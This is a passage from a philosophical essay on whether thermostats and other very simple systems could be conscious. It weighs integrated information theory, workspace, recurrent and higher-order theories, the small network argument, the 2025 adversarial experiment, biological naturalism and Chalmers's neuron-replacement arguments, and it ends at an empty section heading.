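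So the argument limits what the evidence can support, though it doesn't show that the theory is unscientific. We could never learn from people's reports that a looped photodiode feels something and that a one-way photodiode with the same output does not.

### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. News reports had presented it as a leading theory after an experimental contest with global workspace theory. The signatories objected that the experiments had not tested its central claims, and they also objected to its implications, including that grids could be conscious. Chalmers, who thought the theory had many problems, compared the letter to dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute. Critics repeated the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Tononi and his colleagues answered that the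 real conflict was between their approach, which starts from experience, and the more usual one, which starts from what the brain computes.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the theory from a strong one. The weak form is only the claim that integration and variety in the brain's activity help to explain differences in people's consciousness. Results from the perturbational complexity index support this claim. The strong form is the claim that experience is identical with the structure the formula describes, wherever that structure occurs. Only the strong form applies to thermostats, and the evidence for the weak form does little to support the strong form.

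Researchers sometimes describe the index and similar measures as approximations to Φ. Barrett and colleagues object that an approximation needs a known limit on its error, and no limit can be known when Φ has no definite value for a brain. They call the measures proxies, just as a country's economic output is a proxy for its standard of living. A proxy can be very useful to a doctor, but we could not conclude from a low score that a metal strip had a Φ of zero.

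"Pseudoscience" still seems the wrong word, because the strong form makes some risky predictions about people. Oizumi and colleagues infer, for example, that a person whose cortical neurons were all silent but ready to fire would still be conscious. The prediction would be difficult to test, but it differs sharply from what most rival theories predict, and a clear failure would count against the theory.

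### What the axioms have to do

Unlike Searle's claim about structure, integrated information theory specifies the required structure without using the word "conscious", and anyone who accepts the formula can apply it to a diagram and get the same result. But most of the support for connecting this structure with experience has to come from the theory's axioms, which are not strong enough to provide it.

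One gap lies between the axioms and the postulates. Even if every experience is a single whole, it doesn't follow that whatever produces it must be a whole in the formula's sense. A newspaper photograph can show a single face although its dots don't affect one another. Experience may differ from photographs, since a photograph needs someone to look at it, but that claim needs an argument. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to postulates as an inference to a good explanation, not as a proof.

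The claim that the postulates are sufficient is even harder to accept. Albantakis and colleagues reason that no other property is essential to experience, so a conscious system needs no other physical property. But a list of everything essential to how a fire looks and feels could leave out oxygen, which a fire needs. Experience might similarly depend on something that introspection does not reveal. If so, a pair of units could satisfy all the postulates and feel nothing.

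Exclusion is doubtful even as an axiom. Barrett and colleagues think it is reasonable, but admit that it is not obvious from introspection, as the other axioms are supposed to be. *The Problem with Phi* (2015) argues that the theory gives no justification for it. Exclusion also has the strange consequence that a conscious loop would stop being conscious in its own right if someone wired it into a larger system with a higher score, even if nothing inside the loop had changed. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that this conflicts with the axiom that experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues answer that an experience can be independent of any observer's point of view and still depend on the matter around it. This answer removes the contradiction but gives no reason to believe in exclusion.

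Searle could accept the theory's claim that a conscious system must be integrated but deny that every integrated system is conscious. That would rule out a simple one-way thermostat without having to count photodiodes and grids as conscious. He would still have to explain why a unified experience needs parts that affect one another in both directions. The condition would also exclude less than he wants, since a thermostat with a one-degree margin might satisfy it.

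## Functional roles as the required structure

Many other scientific theories of consciousness identify the required structure with a function performed inside the system, such as sharing information or tracking the system's own states. Three of the best known are global workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and higher-order theory. Their defenders take all three to exclude the thermostat on Searle's wall, but it is hard to state the theories precisely without implying that something almost as simple is conscious.

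### What the thermostat lacks

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In his account, many specialised processors, or modules, work unconsciously and in parallel in the brain. They compete to get information into a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning information back to them, and only information in the workspace is conscious. The theory fits what happens when someone looks at a cat with one eye and a house with the other. They see the cat for a few seconds and then the house, but not both at once.

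Theorists disagree about what exactly a workspace requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, compare three published lists of conditions and draw up their own. On their reading of the theory, a system is conscious if and only if:

1. it contains a set of modules that work in parallel
2. the modules' representations compete to get through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules' activity and the workspace's current contents affect which ones win
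3. the workspace maintains and works on these representations, partly to make them more consistent with one another
4. the workspace broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules

A plain thermostat has one sensor and one output, so it has no competition and nowhere to broadcast.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed recurrent processing theory. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas of the brain. Lamme thinks people are not yet aware of anything at this stage, and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. The theory therefore requires signals to travel in loops within the system. In a thermostat, signals go from the strip to the switch and can return only through the air in the room.

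Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious only if its owner also represents being in that state. In one kind of experiment, a small arrow appears briefly, followed by a larger one that hides it. People say they saw only the second arrow, but they respond to it faster when the first one pointed the same way. According to these theories, they represented the first arrow but did not represent themselves as seeing it. A thermostat's switch responds to the strip but only passes the signal on, and nothing in the device represents the strip as sensing cold.

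### Two neurons, seven neurons, a box in the hall

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, claim that for each of the main models of consciousness, a tiny network meets all of the model's requirements, but few people would call that network conscious. If loops are enough, two neurons that send signals to each other qualify. If consciousness depends on neurons firing in synchrony, three are enough. Some theories require neurons to compete until one wins and settles into a stable exchange with its inputs, and a network of seven can do that. They also describe the thermostat as a network of two neurons, one that senses and one that works the heater. It is their example of a device that links perception with action, which some theories treat as central to consciousness.

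Two-unit loops are also common in household electronics. In one widely used kind of computer memory, a pair of switching circuits stores each bit, and each circuit's output keeps the other in its current state. A digital thermostat with a kilobyte of this memory contains about 8,000 such loops. Taken literally, the recurrent condition therefore rules out a thermostat with a metal strip but not a digital one like this.

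*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) gives a similar example for workspace theory, in which two outer neurons connect to a small workspace with feedback. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions require only a little more. For example, a box could connect a thermometer, a smoke detector and a window sensor. Each device sends the box a reading with an urgency score, and the box has room for only one or two readings at a time. After a smoke alarm, it gives extra weight to high temperatures. If the window sensor reports "closed" while the room is cooling fast, the box requests another reading. It sends the readings it accepts back to all three devices, which adjust how often they check. A hobbyist could build this system in a weekend, and it seems to meet all four conditions.

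Doerig and colleagues observe that if any two-stage computation counts as a higher-order representation, higher-order theories imply that any two-stage computer program is conscious. Even the plain thermostat might qualify, since the state of its switch tracks the state of its bimetallic strip. A digital thermostat that records when its own sensor detects cold would be a slightly better candidate.

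These examples don't prove that tiny systems feel nothing, and the argument doesn't assume it. Anyone who offers a theory as a sufficient condition for consciousness has to accept that every system meeting the condition is conscious, or else admit that the condition is incomplete.

### The verdicts

Doerig and colleagues assessed 13 theories against four criteria: whether a theory explains the difference between conscious and unconscious cases in experiments, whether it withstands the unfolding argument, whether it implies that tiny networks are conscious, and whether it can identify which things other than awake humans are conscious.

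In their view, workspace theory does well except on tiny networks. It also counts too many large systems as conscious, because a human brain contains billions of smaller groups of neurons that could each qualify as a workspace. They add that even the immune system could be described as broadcasting information this way. Workspace theory has no rule for choosing among overlapping workspaces, whereas integrated information theory at least has its exclusion rule. Recurrent processing theory fails on tiny networks and also faces the unfolding argument, since a system without loops could give all the same reports.

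They judge higher-order theories differently depending on what "thought" means. If it means a simple second stage of processing, tiny networks qualify as conscious under these theories. If it means thought in the everyday sense, we need a criterion for what counts as thinking in a fish or a machine, and the theories do not yet include one.

Doerig and colleagues suspect that most theories face the same choice. A theory can state a precise condition for consciousness, which tiny systems will meet, or a condition so vague that it avoids this result only because nobody can tell what meets it. The choice resembles Block's between liberalism and chauvinism, but it arises here for theories that scientists test in the laboratory. Doerig and colleagues think attention schema theory, which ties consciousness to a brain's model of its own attention, probably escapes the small network argument because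 the model would have to be fairly complex. But they warn that the argument could still apply once somebody defines such a model precisely.

### Theories for humans only

Perhaps these theories were meant only to separate conscious from unconscious processing in people. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) discusses a "cautious" reading of workspace theory, which she takes from Birch. On this reading, broadcasting is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adults, and the theory does not cover anything else.

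The way scientists developed workspace theory gives this reading some support. They mostly compared occasions when an awake person noticed something with occasions when the same person missed it. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) points out that such work at first treated being awake as a background condition, so the theory is chiefly about what people are conscious of. Broadcasting might make information conscious only in a system that already meets some further condition. A thermostat that broadcasts information could then fail to be conscious because it doesn't meet that condition.

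This is a fair answer to the small network argument, but anyone who gives it can no longer claim to have found the required structure. If broadcasting produces experience only under certain background conditions, we need to know what those conditions are before we can say whether a thermostat meets them.

The cautious reading also fits badly with what the theory's defenders have said. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) proposed that the global availability of information "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state", and Dehaene (2026) repeated this in a lecture at the Collège de France. This sounds like a claim about what experience is. Water is H₂O everywhere, and if experience is global availability, it should likewise occur wherever information is globally available.

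Workspace theorists could reply that only the brain's own kind of workspace counts, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe as a specific neural circuit that evolved for "global flexible sharing". If the circuit itself matters, they need to explain which of its features are essential, as Pylyshyn asked Searle to do. If instead the sharing matters, a small device could do some of it.

### Which extra conditions has anyone earned?

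A defender can instead add a condition. Albantakis rightly objects to arbitrary additions, such as a minimum size, that explain nothing more and only avoid an awkward result. But not every addition is arbitrary. If people sometimes meet a theory's condition and apparently have no experience, the theory needs another condition, whatever we think about thermostats.

Size does badly by this standard. One defender of a small-network model replied to Herzog and colleagues that full consciousness occurs only in networks with many neurons. Herzog and colleagues had already imagined ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, and saw no reason why it would be more conscious than a row of three. The cerebellum has a huge number of neurons that seem to contribute little to experience. A minimum size might still be necessary, but nobody has found a person whose workspace was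 intact except for having too few neurons.

The evidence for requiring varied interactions is much better. The cortex keeps its loops even in dreamless sleep, so loops alone are not enough for consciousness. A defender of recurrent processing therefore has good reason to add that the activity in the loops must be varied.

Unfortunately, a small network can have variety too. Herzog and colleagues describe one with nine neurons in three groups of three, with only weak connections between the groups. Each neuron's state consists of *p* bits, so it has 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a group settle each bit by majority vote, taking 100 milliseconds over the first, 50 over the second, 25 over the third, and so on. The total time in milliseconds is

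100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 × (1 − 1/2ᵖ)

This is always less than 200, so each group can agree on one of an enormous number of states in a fifth of a second. The network therefore scores highly on a measure of complexity that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. Real neurons could not keep voting faster and faster, so the example is only theoretical for large *p*. It still shows that requiring variety is different from requiring size. The evidence from sleep supports requiring variety, but it doesn't show how much is enough.

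Flexible use has similar support. Dehaene and Naccache point out in their 2026 commentary that people recognise faces, analyse sentences and keep their balance without being aware of how they do it, but can talk about conscious information, remember it and combine it with other thoughts. This is a good reason to doubt that information with only one fixed use is conscious, and a thermostat's information has only one. The information from the box in the hall has a few more uses, since three devices use each reading, but those uses never change. Experiments on people don't show how to classify the box, because they mostly compare information that stays within a few specialised processes with information available for almost anything.

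Other proposed conditions look less necessary. One list of conditions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss requires a workspace with limited capacity. They imagine someone whose working memory expands from seven items to ten thousand, and they think this person would still be conscious, and of more things. They also reject the requirement of rich perception, because someone who lost all visual experience but still had the vague feeling of knowing something would presumably still be conscious.

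These judgements are reasonable, but like Chalmers's series of ever simpler systems, they don't show that experience could survive all the changes at once. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini notice that their own method stops giving a clear answer if all the parallel modules are removed, because they would have no strong intuition that what remained was conscious.

They also think the small network objection is stronger against simple programs with few abilities, such as CMattie, which scheduled university seminars by email, than against agents built on large language models. That may be so, but their four conditions don't include having a range of abilities. If it matters, they should add it as a condition and explain why.

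### A monitor that tells seeing from imagining

Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, offer the most detailed set of extra conditions. They defend a version of higher-order theory called perceptual reality monitoring, in which the higher-order mechanism has three functions. It distinguishes sensory activity caused by the outside world from activity the brain produces itself, as in imagination. It separates meaningful signals from noise, and it sends its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They call this last requirement the most important, and conclude that no network of a few units could meet all three.

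According to the theory, experience comes from a mechanism for judging what is real, and such a mechanism would be of little use if it could not affect the beliefs and actions of the system that has it. The requirements therefore have a justification beyond excluding small networks, which makes them a better answer than requiring a minimum number of neurons.

But the first two jobs may not need much machinery. When a cricket sings, a single neuron helps to damp its hearing in time with its own chirps, so that it can still hear other sounds. Distinguishing its own chirps from its neighbours' is simpler than distinguishing seeing from imagining, but the example suggests that a very small circuit could do a crude version of the task. The third requirement, the general system for beliefs and decisions, is therefore the main basis for excluding simple systems.

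That requirement excludes a thermostat, but it might also exclude newborn babies and many animals, depending on how much reasoning it demands. The experiments that support higher-order theories test only people who can reason, so they cannot show what happens to experience without reasoning. Michel and Lau explain well why a monitor would be useful to a creature that reasons, but they have not shown that a creature must reason to feel anything.

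They reply, on behalf of the older higher-order thought theory, that a higher-order state has to be something like a thought, and they doubt that small networks have the concepts that thought requires. Whether they are right depends on what a concept is. On McCarthy's generous approach to belief, a device that monitored its own sensor might well have a belief about its own state, while on Searle's stricter approach it would have no beliefs at all. So for anyone who holds this theory, the old dispute about whether thermostats have beliefs bears on the question of consciousness, though the two had seemed separate.

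### Letting the small systems in

Lamme took the remaining option and accepted that very small networks with loops are slightly conscious. Albantakis thinks any complete theory will eventually have to accept something similar. If a theory gives sufficient conditions for consciousness, there must be a simplest system that meets them, and calling that system conscious may well seem absurd to us. But calling it unconscious for that reason alone means denying that the conditions are sufficient.

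She is right that there must be a simplest case, but it need not be tiny. If the true condition included a general system for reasoning, the simplest conscious thing might still have millions of parts. Her argument is a reason to accept what a well-supported theory implies, but it doesn't establish that the current theories, as worded, are supported well enough for us to believe in conscious memory chips.

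Doerig and colleagues object that no data could show whether a pair of neurons is conscious or where the scale stops, because scientists cannot compare conscious and unconscious cases in such simple systems the way they do in people.

It is also unclear how small experiences relate to larger ones. Herzog and colleagues imagine two separate networks of three neurons, each with its own consciousness, and ask what happens when somebody connects them. The two consciousnesses might merge, remain separate, or form new combinations, and the idea of a loop or a broadcast does not determine which.

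Someone who accepts tiny minds on these grounds still has no particular reason to accept conscious thermostats. A pair of neurons meets Lamme's condition, but a thermostat whose strip only pushes a switch does not. The condition is therefore more restrictive than Chalmers's unconstrained principle, under which both contain information and therefore have experience.

### The 2025 contest

Researchers have also tested these theories by experiment, rather than by arguments about small networks. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome of the largest such test so far. Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers and agreed in advance what results would count against each theory. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

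The researchers tested 256 people. They recorded the brain activity of 120 with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, and of 102 with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All the participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button when they saw certain targets, so the researchers could separate activity related to seeing from activity related to the task.

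The theories made different predictions about three things:

| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what someone sees | The prefrontal cortex, at the front, must take part | Mainly the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front |
| How it keeps it there | A burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts |
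| Which areas work together | Brief links between the front and the visual areas | Lasting links among areas at the back |

Workspace theory did worst on the second prediction. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded bursts at both predicted times. Many recorded a response when the picture appeared, so the equipment was sensitive enough. But the prefrontal cortex did not respond as predicted when the picture vanished, although people's experience had plainly changed. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but not which particular face or object it was, and they found only weak and doubtful signs of which way it was facing.

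Integrated information theory passed the agreed test on duration, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. It failed the test of the third prediction because the links among areas at the back were brief. Ferrante and colleagues treat this failure as the most direct challenge to the theory, but only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most, so the recordings may have missed something. The planned measure of links did not support workspace theory either, though a second measure that the researchers tried afterwards fitted it better.

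These failures count against specific claims about the human brain. Ferrante and colleagues say they tested each theory's proposed location in the brain because its mathematical or computational core is much harder to test directly. A workspace theorist could place the workspace outside the prefrontal cortex and keep the rest of the theory. The box in the hall has no prefrontal cortex, so it would meet the conditions as well as before.

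The experiment also could not show where experience stops, because everyone in it was awake and could see the pictures clearly.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that different theories make some of the same predictions about the front or the back of the cortex, so a result there does not clearly favour or refute any one of them. This matters even more for simple systems, because theories that agree about an area of the cortex may disagree completely about a memory chip.

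*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. The results could show whether the predictions hold in brains much smaller than ours, but even a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is far more complex than a thermostat.

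## Life and biological material as the required structure

Searle thought consciousness was a biological process, so he did not expect it to be explained only by how a system shares or monitors information. Several philosophers and scientists agree, and they have tried to identify the feature of living things that consciousness depends on, which Searle did not specify.

### Stomachs, leaves and hearts

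In his exchange with Chalmers, Searle compares consciousness to digestion and photosynthesis, and an artificial brain to an artificial heart. These processes depend on particular materials to different degrees. Digesting means breaking down food, so a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest anything. A heart only has to move blood, which a metal pump can do. Photosynthesis is in between, because it needs light and certain kinds of chemical reaction, but not exactly the ones in plants.

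Photosynthesis also shows how scientists might get from the biology to the more general principles that Searle hoped for. Purple sulphur bacteria use hydrogen sulphide where plants use water, and they produce sulphur instead of oxygen. Around 1930 the microbiologist Cornelis van Niel compared the two processes and described both with one equation:

CO₂ + 2H₂A + light → CH₂O + H₂O + 2A

In plants A is oxygen, and in the bacteria it is sulphur. Van Niel could generalise because the bacteria, like plants, grew on carbon dioxide in the light, so he could tell that they were doing something similar. Without such a sign for consciousness, anyone looking for its general principle has to start with animals, and needs a further reason to think that what matters in animals matters everywhere.

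### Experience as an aid to decisions

The philosopher Catherine Wilson offers an evolutionary reason in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*. Some things animals do to survive are hard to automate, such as dealing with a surprise, learning a new skill or rehearsing an action mentally. An unconscious mechanism might manage them, but Wilson thinks it would need more energy and more elaborate machinery than an animal could support, and that natural selection therefore produced conscious animals.

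Part of Wilson's evidence comes from blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see. Someone with blindsight can post a letter through a horizontal slot or a vertical one, but doesn't know what to do when faced with both. Wilson takes this as a sign that animals sometimes need consciousness to choose. She acknowledges that the difficulty could instead arise because the damage has also impaired the person's unconscious processing.

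Chalmers asked why it was crazy to think that a thermostat might be conscious. Wilson answers that it is "stuck to the wall". A thermostat has no decisions to make and no use for an experience of the world around it.

Wilson at least gives a reason for ruling out thermostats, which Searle did not. But being fixed to a wall can't be what matters, because someone could attach the thermostat to a robot vacuum cleaner, which moves around and chooses where to go. She adds that a thermostat has no ancestors that evolved consciousness. Yet she allows that synthetic animals might be conscious if they copied the right features of real ones, and they would have no such ancestors either. The required structure seems to be whatever makes flexible decisions possible. This is a functional role, and evolution explains how animals came to have it.

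Wilson also mentions a comparison with weight that a panpsychist could use against her. Weight is useful to animals because it keeps them on the ground, but natural selection did not create it. Selection only affected how much each species weighs. If experience is like weight, evolution could explain why animals have rich and useful experiences without implying that simpler things have none. Similarly, fireflies evolved the ability to produce light, but stars produce light without having evolved that ability.

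She replies that panpsychists haven't said what they mean by "very simple" consciousness in electrons or chairs. This complaint is reasonable, since Chalmers's bare flash of experience is hard to imagine. But knowing what consciousness is for in animals would not show that it occurs nowhere else.

### Self-maintenance

Searle called his own view "biological naturalism". In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the term for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't think they have to be made of carbon.

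Living cells constantly rebuild themselves, including the membranes that separate them from their surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory produces cars, not itself. A thermostat doesn't produce itself either, although people often use it to explain how bodies work. It keeps a room at 20°C much as a person's body keeps their blood at about 37°C. But if the thermostat fails, the room gets cold, usually without harming the thermostat, whereas a person whose body stops regulating its temperature may die.

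Self-production is more than a new name for Searle's causal powers, because biologists can define it without mentioning experience. Seth also tries to explain why self-production should matter for consciousness. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when the signals don't match. Seth thinks the contents of our experience are the brain's best guesses. Its guesses about the body are mainly for controlling it, which might explain why emotions feel good or bad in a way that the sight of a table does not. He suggests there may be a formless feeling of being alive underneath all other experience.

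Seth connects this with metabolism through the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. The principle is based on surprisal, which measures how unexpected a signal is and equals −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gives the signal. If an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to sensing a comfortable temperature and 0.1 to sensing an uncomfortable one, their surprisals are about 0.15 and 3.3 bits respectively. Free energy is never lower than surprisal, and a creature could, in principle, work it out from its own senses. A creature that keeps its free energy low tends to stay in the conditions it expects, which are mostly the ones in which it can survive. Seth suggests that perception and metabolism may both minimise free energy in the same physical sense, but he notes that this is disputed.

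This part of the explanation doesn't help exclude thermostats. Seth points out that a prediction can serve as a target, so a body "expects" a certain temperature and acts to bring it about. We could describe a thermostat set to 20 degrees in the same way, since it turns on the heater when the room falls to 18. If reducing the difference between the predicted and actual temperature were enough, thermostats would qualify. Only self-production excludes them. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner similarly worries that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

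Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, supports a biological approach but thinks Seth has chosen the wrong basis for it. He gives the example of the male funnel-web spider, which spends nearly all its life in a den catching passing prey but has to go out and face many uncertainties to mate. A spider that always avoided surprises would stay in its den and leave no offspring. Seth answered earlier objections of this kind by saying that living things must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping things the same, and that a spider in its den is already stable.

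His other example is coral. Many corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, which works only if others nearby do it at the same time. A coral never finds out whether it chose the right moment, so good timing cannot make its later sensations more predictable. Godfrey-Smith concludes that animals perceive and predict in order to act, not the other way round. *Steam-engine naturalism*, another commentary on Seth, also objects to his reliance on prediction and free energy.

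If these critics are right, Seth loses most of his explanation of why self-production matters to experience. He can still say that everything known to be conscious is alive, but this is an induction from a biased sample, and Searle could have used it too. Seth concludes from it only that biological naturalism is no more speculative than the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness.

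It is also hard to tell whether metabolism produces experience or only keeps the brain running. Someone whose brain loses its blood supply passes out within about ten seconds, but their neurons also stop signalling normally, so we don't know whether the disrupted metabolism or the disrupted signalling matters. Similarly, a computer needs electricity to run a program, but this doesn't show that the program is made of electricity.

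Seth replies that brains don't cleanly divide signalling from the metabolism that powers it. For example, some of the signals neurons fire seem to protect them from a build-up of harmful chemicals. This suggests that we could not separate the two in a brain, but they might still be separable in other systems. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that real metabolism differs physically from a simulation that performs a similar function, but this doesn't show that consciousness requires real metabolism.

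### Bacteria, plants and anaesthetised patients

Self-production can't be sufficient for a person's consciousness, because an anaesthetised patient's cells keep rebuilding themselves while the patient apparently feels nothing. Bacteria and plants also maintain themselves, and few people are confident that these organisms are conscious.

Seth avoids these difficulties by treating life only as a necessary condition for consciousness. He leaves open what distinguishes conscious living things from the rest, although he suggests that some may be conscious without combining many kinds of information about their bodies and surroundings. If life is necessary for consciousness, thermostats are ruled out. But the anaesthetised patient provides no evidence that it is necessary, because the patient was alive both before and after losing consciousness.

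According to Seth, the biochemist Nick Lane proposes that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane gives the cell a kind of feeling about its own condition. The cell's metabolism maintains this voltage, which changes with the state of the cell and its surroundings. In larger creatures Lane emphasises mitochondria, which are descended from bacteria and release energy from food inside cells. He thinks that the electromagnetic fields they generate contribute to consciousness and that anaesthetics work by disrupting them.

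Lane's proposal could explain how a living patient loses consciousness, and researchers can test the part about anaesthetics. It is less clear why the proposal should exclude thermostats. The voltage across a thermostat's contact also changes with its surroundings, dropping almost to zero when the contact closes. Lane could reply that this voltage comes from the mains and not from metabolism, but he would then need to explain why the source of a voltage affects whether it feels like anything.

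Wilson's condition excludes much more. She points out that a rosebush reacts to changes as a unit but has no nervous system and cannot move as a whole. She thinks corals probably feel no pain, since they can't get away from what harms them. But she suspects many small animals are conscious, including bees and some worms. One marine worm explores its surroundings for food, shows signs of learning, and has brain structures that perform some of the same functions as the human cortex.

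### Rhythms in nervous systems

Godfrey-Smith has proposed that the large-scale electrical activity of nervous systems may matter for consciousness. Neurons send one another brief spikes, but brains also have slower rhythms, which occur when charged particles move back and forth across the membranes of many cells at once. These rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, and researchers have found them in bees, flies and octopuses as well as in people. They also seem useful, since strengthening the slow ones by applying weak currents to the head can affect people's memory. A computer could model these rhythms without having them.

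A thermostat has no such electrical rhythm, because its current flows when the contact closes and stops when it opens. Plants have electrical signals, including the ones that make a Venus flytrap shut, but no nervous system for a rhythm to spread through. Requiring electrical rhythms therefore rules out more systems than requiring metabolism does. Unlike metabolism, these rhythms also clearly change when people lose consciousness.

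Brain rhythms don't disappear in dreamless sleep, and the slow ones are strongest then. So only certain rhythms could be sufficient for consciousness, and to say which ones, Godfrey-Smith might have to describe how widely and variously neurons affect one another. A nonliving network might fit that description. If the electric fields themselves matter, engineers might be able to build a device with similar fields. Consciousness would then require a certain kind of electrical activity but not life.

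### Block on mechanisms

Block, a critic of functionalism since the 1970s, asks in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) whether consciousness depends only on which computations the brain performs or also on what performs them. He distinguishes a role from its realizer, the thing that performs it. A set of gears and an electrical circuit can both add two numbers, so they share a role but have different realizers.

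In a January 2026 interview on the podcast Mindscape, Block says that he cares about mechanisms, whereas Seth cares about materials. Neurons work by moving ions such as potassium and calcium, but Block thinks that other ions, or perhaps even silicon, might also work if the mechanism were similar. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a discussion of Block's article, reports that one candidate he considers is the brain's chemical signalling, as opposed to its electrical signalling.

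Block thinks we don't yet know whether consciousness is more like freezing or more like reasoning. A machine can carry out the computations that describe how a liquid turns into a crystal without anything in it freezing. But a machine that carries out the right computations arguably does reason.

A thermostat has no chemical signalling, so it would fail Block's condition if the chemistry mattered. But Block calls a biological requirement only "equally plausible" and says he has no strong evidence for it. So Pylyshyn's question to Searle about the level at which the relevant powers are found still needs an answer. The condition might also exclude some animals, and Block titled his reply to Seth "A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)".

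Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. In the first, consciousness requires some broad ability that ordinary computers could never have. In the second, a computer might do everything a conscious frog does and still feel nothing, because it is made of the wrong material or its fine-grained processes are of the wrong kind.

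The two versions exclude thermostats for different reasons. If biology matters only because it gives animals certain abilities, we can exclude a thermostat because it lacks those abilities, and the fact that it isn't alive is irrelevant. The second version, which requires biological material itself, gives an additional reason to exclude thermostats, but it has to answer a well-known argument that material makes no difference.

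### Replacing a brain with chips

Pylyshyn gave an early version of this argument in his 1980 commentary on Searle. He imagined replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. He wrote that, on Searle's view, the person would probably go on speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it, a consequence he found astonishing.

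Chalmers turned the idea into two arguments about experience. In the "fading qualia" argument (*qualia* is a philosopher's word for the felt qualities of experience), he asks us to suppose that a silicon brain with a human functional organisation would feel nothing. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Surgeons could replace someone's neurons one at a time, keeping the organisation the same throughout. The person would therefore behave the same throughout.
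2. Somewhere along the way, the person's experience would either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
3. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could end a rich conscious life, which is hard to believe.
4. If it faded, there would be a stage at which the person saw only a faint pink where they used to see bright red. They would still insist that the red was as bright as ever.
5. This person would be rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything they were experiencing, which is also hard to believe.
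6. So the silicon brain probably has experience after all.

Chalmers uses the "dancing qualia" argument against the possibility that silicon would produce different experiences. Suppose that tomatoes look red to someone with their original neurons but would look blue if chips replaced some of those neurons. Surgeons install the chips as a backup and add a switch between the two. Each time someone flips the switch, a tomato changes colour for the person, but they notice nothing because their functional organisation has stayed the same. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe.

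Searle objected that Chalmers merely assumes that the person could not notice the change without showing it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he had already imagined a patient who is going blind as chips replace their brain and wants to say so, but hears their own voice calmly describing what is in front of them.

Chalmers answers that Searle's story would require a "bizarre and arbitrary law" connecting physical states with beliefs. The patient has acquired a new belief, that they are going blind, although the organisation of their brain has not changed and the belief has no effect on anything they do. Searle can say that beliefs depend on neurons too, so replacing the neurons could change what the patient believes. Chalmers still has the better argument, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the chips happened to produce exactly the belief that was true.

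Searle could have said instead that the patient would not notice the change. Seth reports that Block holds roughly this view. If experience depends on material, replacing the neurons would change it, so in Block's view the argument begs the question by treating this result as absurd. Seth adds that experience can change without the person experiencing the change, and cites research on how people miss large changes in what they are looking at.

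That research makes Chalmers's conclusion less certain, but the people in those experiments usually see the change once someone points it out. Chalmers's patient could stare at the tomato, know what to look for, and still miss the change. Someone who thinks material matters has to accept that people could be this badly wrong about their own experience. That would be strange, but Chalmers has not shown it is impossible.

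Other critics doubt that chips could ever replace neurons. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use for signalling. It passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip that replaced a neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Godfrey-Smith argues that a partly silicon brain would inevitably work differently inside and would behave differently. If so, we would have no reason to expect its experience to stay the same. Seth concludes that we can learn little about the actual world by imagining a replacement that the laws of nature probably do not allow.

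This is a serious objection to using the argument to show that silicon machines could be conscious. It is a weaker objection to Chalmers's more general claim that any two systems with the same organisation have the same experience. If only living neurons can have the organisation of a human brain, that claim might still be true, but we could not infer anything about silicon from it.

Schwitzgebel raises a different problem for people who think material matters. He thinks intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere in the universe from many different materials, and that it would be odd if only creatures made like us were conscious. If they agree with him, they have to explain why some differences matter and others don't. Searle has this problem too, because he allows that Martians might have minds.

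### From a silicon brain to a thermostat

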